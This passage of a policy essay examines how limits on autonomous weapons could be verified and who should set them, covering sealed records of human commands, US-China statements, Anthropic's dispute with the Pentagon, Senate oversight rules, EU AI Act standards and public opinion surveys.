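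The advantages and disadvantages of restraint also change over time. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave up anti-personnel mines under the 1997 treaty even though Russia never joined it. They accepted this one-sided restraint while the risk seemed low, then withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Technology can also make restraint easier. Better optical fibre, for example, would reduce the disadvantage of restraint even against a rival that automates.

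### Why inspectors can't simply look

During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann write that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be nearly as easy to check, because an inspector can see whether a vehicle has room for people. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who favour a ban on autonomous weapons.

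Hardly any government would give up remotely piloted drones, and a treaty that allows them has to distinguish between two ways of using them. A drone that finds a tank can wait for the operator to approve the attack or attack without approval, using the same airframe, camera, computer and warhead. Gubrud and Altmann warned that going from one mode to the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

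Reading a drone's software wouldn't prove that it will remain under human control. An army could install different software after the inspection, and few armies would let a rival study code that might reveal how to fool their sensors. Gubrud and Altmann considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that no autonomous option exists. Even if the software stayed the same, a commander could order operators to approve whatever appears on the screen, so that the drone still waits for a person but nobody exercises judgement.

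The two physicists expected that a state would struggle to hide a large programme, because powerful autonomous weapons need extensive tests. Their argument is probably less reassuring now, because an army can openly test terminal guidance, which a treaty might permit, and learn much of what it would need for a prohibited weapon. It can also train and test recognition software indoors on recorded combat video.

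### Sealed records of human decisions

Since inspectors can't establish what a drone could do, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards what a person did. Their scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the hash. For an attack on a tank, the scheme would work roughly as follows:

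1. The operator and the commander unlock the console with physical keys that identify them.
2. The console records what the operator sees, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands to select and attack the tank.
3. The state keeps this record. A tamper-proof "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, stores only the record's hash and the time of the command.
4. The console sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the drone, which separately notes when the weapon fires.
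5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes.

If another country later alleges that the drone attacked by itself, the organisation can ask for the record and recalculate its hash. A match shows that the state hasn't altered the record since the attack. The times show whether the command came before the shot, and the hash on the drone shows that it was in contact with that console. The state reveals nothing about its other attacks, because inspectors hold only the hashes of those records, which are meaningless on their own.

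The scheme would also cover the exceptions that Gubrud and Altmann allowed, such as guns that stop incoming shells. If people have time to react, such a gun should wait for a human decision until it must fire for safety.

Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* argued that these records, together with routine inspections and national intelligence, should be enough to deter cheating. They thought no state would run the risk for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". In the game's terms, they expected a high chance of detection and a small gain from cheating, but the war in Ukraine has made that gain look much less hypothetical.

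### What the records would miss

Gubrud and Altmann called the scheme a conceptual sketch and admitted that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A hash shows that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true when it was made. A state could let software issue the command and feed the console a fabricated video of an operator's hands, which was hard to make in 2013 but is easy now. The glass box would then seal the false record as securely as a real one.

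The scheme also covers only weapons that a state has registered and fitted with boxes. A workshop that builds thousands of cheap drones a month could leave the boxes out of some. Other countries would then depend on intelligence or captured drones to detect the omission. Captured drones reveal a lot during a war but are rarely available before one. A state could also claim it lost an incriminating record in combat.

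Even an accurate record proves only that somebody gave the command. If it shows that an operator approved an attack after two seconds, investigators would have evidence about the quality of the decision that they could not get by inspecting the drone, but they would still need an agreed standard to judge it by.

The records also cannot reduce the military disadvantage of complying. A drone that loses its link after the operator marks a tank could comply, because the command came first, but one that finds its own target after losing the link could not, and jamming makes that capability attractive. A state might conclude from the records that its rival had been restrained so far, yet still doubt that the rival would stay restrained on the first day of a war, when a software update could remove the approval step across a whole fleet.

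Later researchers have mostly looked for things that are easier to observe. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed mechanisms for arms inspections and continuous monitoring. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, suggested that states might regulate the physical characteristics of AI-enabled weapons, since inspectors can't easily see their software. A treaty could, for instance, limit the range or explosive charge of drones that can attack on their own. Inspectors could measure both, but the limits would also apply to drones that people control, so armies would give up more than the treaty's purpose required.

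Better engineering could close some of these gaps, for example by making the boxes harder to deceive. But states would still have to accept the inspections, and Gubrud and Altmann assumed that they would.

### What rivals have agreed

So far, rivals have agreed only on statements, none of which is binding or provides for inspections.

| Statement | United States | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
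| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Joined | Joined | Responsible military use of AI in general |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Led it | Did not join | Testing, training, oversight, ability to deactivate |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Joined | Did not join | Broad principles, including human control of nuclear use |
| Leaders' statement, Lima, November 2024 | Joined | Joined | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
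| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not join | Did not join | Human responsibility, testing, chains of command |
| Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Reports an agreement on military decisions | Reports only a general call for human control | No published text on military decisions |

The United States initiated the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states, mostly American allies and partners, had endorsed by late 2024. It calls for military AI to have well-defined uses, for senior officials to oversee high-consequence applications, and for armed forces to be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Russia has not endorsed the declaration, so it has done little for the rivals who most need reassurance.

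The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña, in Spain, hosted successive summits on responsible military AI. At A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. Ukraine could sign while expanding its use of autonomous functions because the declaration affirmed human responsibility for weapons without specifying how much control an operator must have. The United States and China did not sign, although both had joined the statement in The Hague three years earlier, so even voluntary principles had lost support among the strongest military powers.

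The two countries have made some progress on managing accidents. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). If an American drone attacked a Chinese ship by mistake, Washington could use the channel to say quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that. A sealed record showing no human command might help, even if the two states had never agreed to ban anything.

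#### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", the administration's term for AI. In the same sentence, he added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

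Those are two different rules. Suppose an officer orders an offensive in which 500 drones find and attack targets on their own. The "major actions" rule could allow this, since a human launched the operation, but the "any decisions" rule might require a person to take part in each of the 500 choices. Bessent's later summary, that no major operation should begin without a human, fits the looser "major actions" rule.

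China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report doesn't mention military decisions. Neither government has published a text describing an agreement on them, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither has explained how the understanding would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

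Bessent argued that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. That may be true of a promise that a human will start every major operation, because hardly any government plans to let software start one. But a promise to keep people involved in each attack would affect how well both armies could fight a war over Taiwan, where each would presumably try to jam the other's signals. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and could put something in writing there.

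### Why nuclear use was easier

After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, the White House said both had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). This put the commitment in writing, at least on the American side. On military AI in general, the statement included only a call for prudence.

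Even this took a year of "grinding diplomacy", according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). The United States, Britain and France had already made the commitment in 2022. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that China resisted a public declaration until the Lima meeting.

The agreement was possible partly because it required each state to give up little. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. A leader who let software launch nuclear weapons would risk an accidental war and give up personal power over one of the most important decisions a government can make. If this would leave a state worse off whatever its rival does, restraint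 is best for every value of *p*, and the state can promise it without verifying the rival's behavior.

The wording is also narrow. It covers a decision that a few people might make once, not the decisions about drones that junior operators make thousands of times a day. It leaves both countries free to use AI in warning systems and war plans. If software reported 200 incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, the president would control the decision in the statement's sense but would depend almost entirely on the machine.

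The pressures that affect drones also affect nuclear weapons. In the 1980s the Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, cutting the link between commanders and missiles much as jamming cuts the link to a drone. It built a system called Perimeter, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. According to later accounts, its designers considered a fully automatic version but decided to leave the launch to the officers.

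Some limits on conventional weapons would share the features that made the nuclear statement possible. The United States and China could promise, for example, that no weapon would attack the other's nuclear missiles or early-warning radars unless a person had approved that target. Such targets are few and mostly fixed, so waiting for approval would be only a small disadvantage, and an attack that nobody ordered could start a nuclear war that neither government wanted.

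## Who may set the limits inside a state

Suppliers, ministers, legislators, technical committees and voters within a state may all want different limits on machine autonomy, although diplomats speak as if the state had a single view. In 2026 American diplomats opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while a Senate committee approved binding rules for America's own forces. The Pentagon, meanwhile, blacklisted a supplier that had insisted on setting limits itself.

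### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The supplier was Anthropic, an American company that makes the AI model Claude. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

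On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. It refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant "supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

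The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so two courts heard Anthropic's challenges. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under the narrower law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court considered that designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

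The Washington judges disagreed mainly about the word "manipulate". Under the 2018 law they were applying, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that this doesn't require a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that the same list of verbs includes "sabotage", and argued that Congress had meant deceptive acts, not restrictions that a contractor openly states and enforces. Neither reading of the law would show whether Claude is reliable enough to select targets.

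The government's case starts with an officer in the middle of an operation. Suppose a headquarters uses Claude to sort intelligence reports, and on the second day Anthropic decides that it never agreed to this kind of mission. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memorandum supplied most of the Pentagon's reasons, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The court replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't keep using an old version forever.

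The government also has the democratic argument that voters can remove a president who uses weapons badly, but not a company's directors. According to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), Hegseth's central point is that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The problem would grow with the number of suppliers. If a drone contained software from five companies, each with its own list of forbidden missions, the army could use it only for missions that all five allowed.

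On the other side, a company may know better than its customers where its product fails, and in most industries it can decline to sell for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic's terms didn't stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with somebody else's model. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" also agrees to uses it can't foresee, and the word "lawful" offers little reassurance, because US law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons in general and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that governs them.

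Both arguments can be right about the contract itself. Anthropic could refuse the term, and the Pentagon could then buy from someone else. The designation went further because it restricted how the Pentagon's contractors could use Claude. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a practical reason, but it would justify excluding almost any supplier whose restrictions the Pentagon disliked. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

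On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, also warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. The exclusion stands while the petition is pending. It was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

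Better engineering could ease part of the dispute. For instance, the Pentagon could run a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and test each new version before installing it, so that no officer would discover a new restriction during an operation. Tests could also show how often the model misidentifies targets. But even if the model worked as promised, the two sides would still disagree about who decides how it may be used.

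### What the Senate committee approved

The argument that elected officials should set the limits doesn't favour the Pentagon over Congress, whose members are also elected. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 for its draft of the annual defence bill, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft contains the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons.

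The bill keeps the standard in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", and gives it more content. According to Liang, the systems it covers would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them, and to intervene or end the operation;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

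The bill would also write the directive's senior review into law, set criteria for testing, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't include a separate proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to stop autonomous weapons. The Republican majority accepted a text that largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

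These rules could be stricter than the directive for some weapons. The directive can allow a tank-hunting drone that nobody can contact after launch. Under the Senate text, the army would have to explain how operators supervise such a drone and intervene. Its lawyers might argue that supervision before launch and a self-destruct timer are enough, so Congress could have the same argument about timing that Norway and Israel had in Geneva. The record-keeping rule resembles the traceability requirement that the Geneva group dropped three months later.

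The bill also covers both uses that Anthropic had prohibited. It would let the Pentagon use AI to apply lethal force as long as people exercise appropriate judgment, which is far more permissive than Anthropic's terms. It would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, although Liang considers its surveillance protections less specific than those in other Democratic proposals. If the bill became law, a supplier that accepted "any lawful use" would be accepting limits that legislators had debated in advance and that applied equally to its competitors. The supplier could still think those limits too loose, but it would have a weaker claim that its own restrictions were filling a gap in the law.

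The House of Representatives committee's version is lighter and leaves most of the detail to the Pentagon. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying which commanders or operators authorise, supervise and end each use of force, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

The main reason to put such rules in a statute is that the Pentagon can change a directive by itself. Basumallik and colleagues quote Hegseth's January strategy memo, where he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users want. This is a judgement about inductive risk, or which kind of mistake would be worse. He may be right, but his office gives him no special insight into how much danger to civilians or soldiers is worth accepting for speed. With a statute,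 Congress would have to make that judgement openly.

The usual objection is that a statute is hard to update. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after a year or two, which would force Congress to revisit them. They also point out that the Senate text doesn't mention the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it isn't clear whether officials could still use it.

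Congress already has some ways to check what the Pentagon does. Earlier defence acts require the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The act for 2026 also requires written notice of each waiver within 30 days, and the notice itself must be unclassified. So legislators should be able to find out whether any weapon has gone through senior review.

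The new provisions were not yet law in early December. On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to end debate on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Senators were voting on the whole bill, so the result is weak evidence of their views on autonomous weapons. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's was still the committee draft (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A later draft is dated 8 December and refers to a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise between the two chambers (U.S. House of Representatives, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if the enacted version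 keeps them.

Parliaments can also try to influence policy without passing a law. Belgium's parliament passed a resolution in July 2018 calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and by 2026 Belgium was among the countries leading the push for a treaty. The resolution may have contributed to this, but it did not bind the government.

### Technical committees under the AI Act

EU legislators passed a law on human oversight but left much of its content to others. Article 14 of the AI Act lists what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, but it includes no test for whether they can. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the detail, and a joint committee has been drafting standards on human oversight and other subjects. National standards bodies nominate the committee's experts, many of whom work for companies that the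 Act regulates.

Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, a system that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Companies that supply credit-scoring software can assess their own compliance without an outside inspector. For them, a standard on oversight may matter more in daily work than Article 14 itself.

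To test whether a bank's employees can oversee a credit model, the committee could plant errors for them to catch, as airports do with security staff. Statisticians can work out how many errors the test needs for a reliable result, and psychologists can advise on how to stop employees from recognising them. But someone must also make two decisions that expertise in testing doesn't settle: whether catching 60 per cent of the errors is enough, and whether missing a wrongful refusal is as bad as missing a loan that the customer will never repay.

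Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute raised this objection in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Standards bodies lack the democratic legitimacy to settle questions of value, because their discussions are technical and tend to exclude the public and other non-experts. But if they write down only what everybody already agrees on, as one major standards body has usually done, they leave the hard questions to the companies that build and use the systems. In the bank example, the standard might require the supplier to "take suitable measures against automation bias" and document them. The supplier would then decide what counts as suitable, and customers might take compliance as proof that oversight works.

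Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, thinks the providers of AI systems are increasingly setting the standards by which they are supposed to be measured.

Supporters of leaving the details to standards bodies reply that legislators can't write test procedures. Few members of a parliament could say how to hide errors in a batch of loan decisions, and if they put a procedure into the Act, they would have to amend the Act to correct it. Standards bodies have done similar work for lifts and medical devices for decades. The EU also keeps some control, because the Commission can write its own specifications if a standard deals poorly with fundamental rights.

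This is a good reason to delegate the method of measurement, but not the pass mark. Legislators could decide what share of wrongful refusals reviewers must catch and let the committee work out how to measure it. Legislators would have to choose that number on limited evidence, but a committee would have no better evidence about how much error society should accept. Delegation also gave the standards bodies an influence over timing that legislators hadn't intended, because their lateness helped to delay Article 14.

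Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that standards should instead require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting. People with a better claim to decide could then judge the results in their own setting. For example, a bank would publish how many planted errors its reviewers caught, perhaps separately for different groups of applicants, and a regulator could find the figure too low. The proposal depends on someone having the power to make the bank improve, because an applicant who learns that reviewers miss 40 per cent of wrongful refusals can't do much alone.

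### What the public thinks

Campaigners often claim that the public is on their side, and most international polls support this claim. In 2018, the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Across the countries, 61 per cent opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22 per cent supported it. In a second Ipsos poll, covering 28 countries around the end of 2020, 62 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent were in favour.

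In a 2018 Ipsos survey, a majority opposed these weapons in several countries whose governments have resisted a broad ban, including China (60 per cent), Russia (59 per cent) and the United States (52 per cent). In India, supporters outnumbered opponents. The figures for China and India are less representative than the others because the survey was conducted online, and internet users there tended to be richer, more urban and better educated than the general population.

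Some supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also use these polls in a legal argument based on the Martens clause. This clause, from an 1899 treaty, provides that where no specific rule applies, people in war remain under the protection of "the dictates of public conscience". The supporters cite public opposition as evidence that autonomous weapons go against that conscience.

In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Horowitz tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons is. Earlier surveys had asked Americans about the weapons without giving any context. Horowitz ran two experiments that randomly assigned respondents to read different scenarios. Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if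 doing so would protect American troops.

The Ipsos question and Horowitz's scenarios measure different things. Someone can dislike autonomous weapons in general and still want them if a rival has them, much as a government can prefer mutual restraint but automate when it doubts its rival will hold back. Neither answer is obviously the person's real opinion. The Ipsos question leaves out what a country could lose by going without the weapons, and a scenario about protecting American soldiers leaves out the villagers near the target. A scenario about a family sheltering beside a tank might well have lowered support.

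#### Newer surveys

Later research suggests that some of the opposition to autonomous weapons depends on beliefs about how well they perform. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested which worries mattered most in an experiment with a large sample of Americans. Attitudes depended significantly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than systems under human control. The researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition.

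That is hard to reconcile with the Ipsos polls, in which about two-thirds of opponents agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. People may endorse a moral reason when a pollster offers it but give it less weight when they judge a concrete case. Dignity may also matter to people in ways that a short experiment doesn't measure. The job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed seemed to value human decisions for more than their accuracy, although rejecting a job applicant is very different from firing a weapon.

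Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to make people accept autonomous weapons. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues compared American surveys from 2018 and 2020 in *Adopting AI* (2023). People who knew more about AI were more supportive of self-driving vehicles, automated surgery and automated cyber defence, but not of autonomous weapons. Opposition to military uses grew slightly between the two surveys. Both predate ChatGPT and most of the drone warfare in Ukraine, so opinion may have changed since.

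#### What survey answers can justify

A government that says its people want autonomous weapons should be able to show it, which most governments would find difficult given the polls. Steady majorities against these weapons across dozens of countries are also a good reason to hold a public debate before fielding them. They are a weaker reason to bind a state permanently, because the same people might answer differently after reading about a rival's weapons programme.

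Polls are least helpful on the details that governments are negotiating. Someone's answer to "Do you oppose lethal autonomous weapons?" doesn't show whether they would let a ship's gun fire at missiles without approval, or how long they would let a drone search a valley. Researchers could ask about such cases directly, telling respondents how many soldiers and civilians would be expected to die and varying both numbers. They could also bring together randomly chosen citizens for several days to question experts and officers before answering. Either method would give legislators a better idea of how the public weighs one kind of error against another.

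Even a perfect survey would leave out some of the people with the most at stake. Americans can accept risks on behalf of their own soldiers, but not on behalf of foreign villagers near a drone's target. Those villagers can't vote in the country that sends the drone, and pollsters rarely ask for their views.
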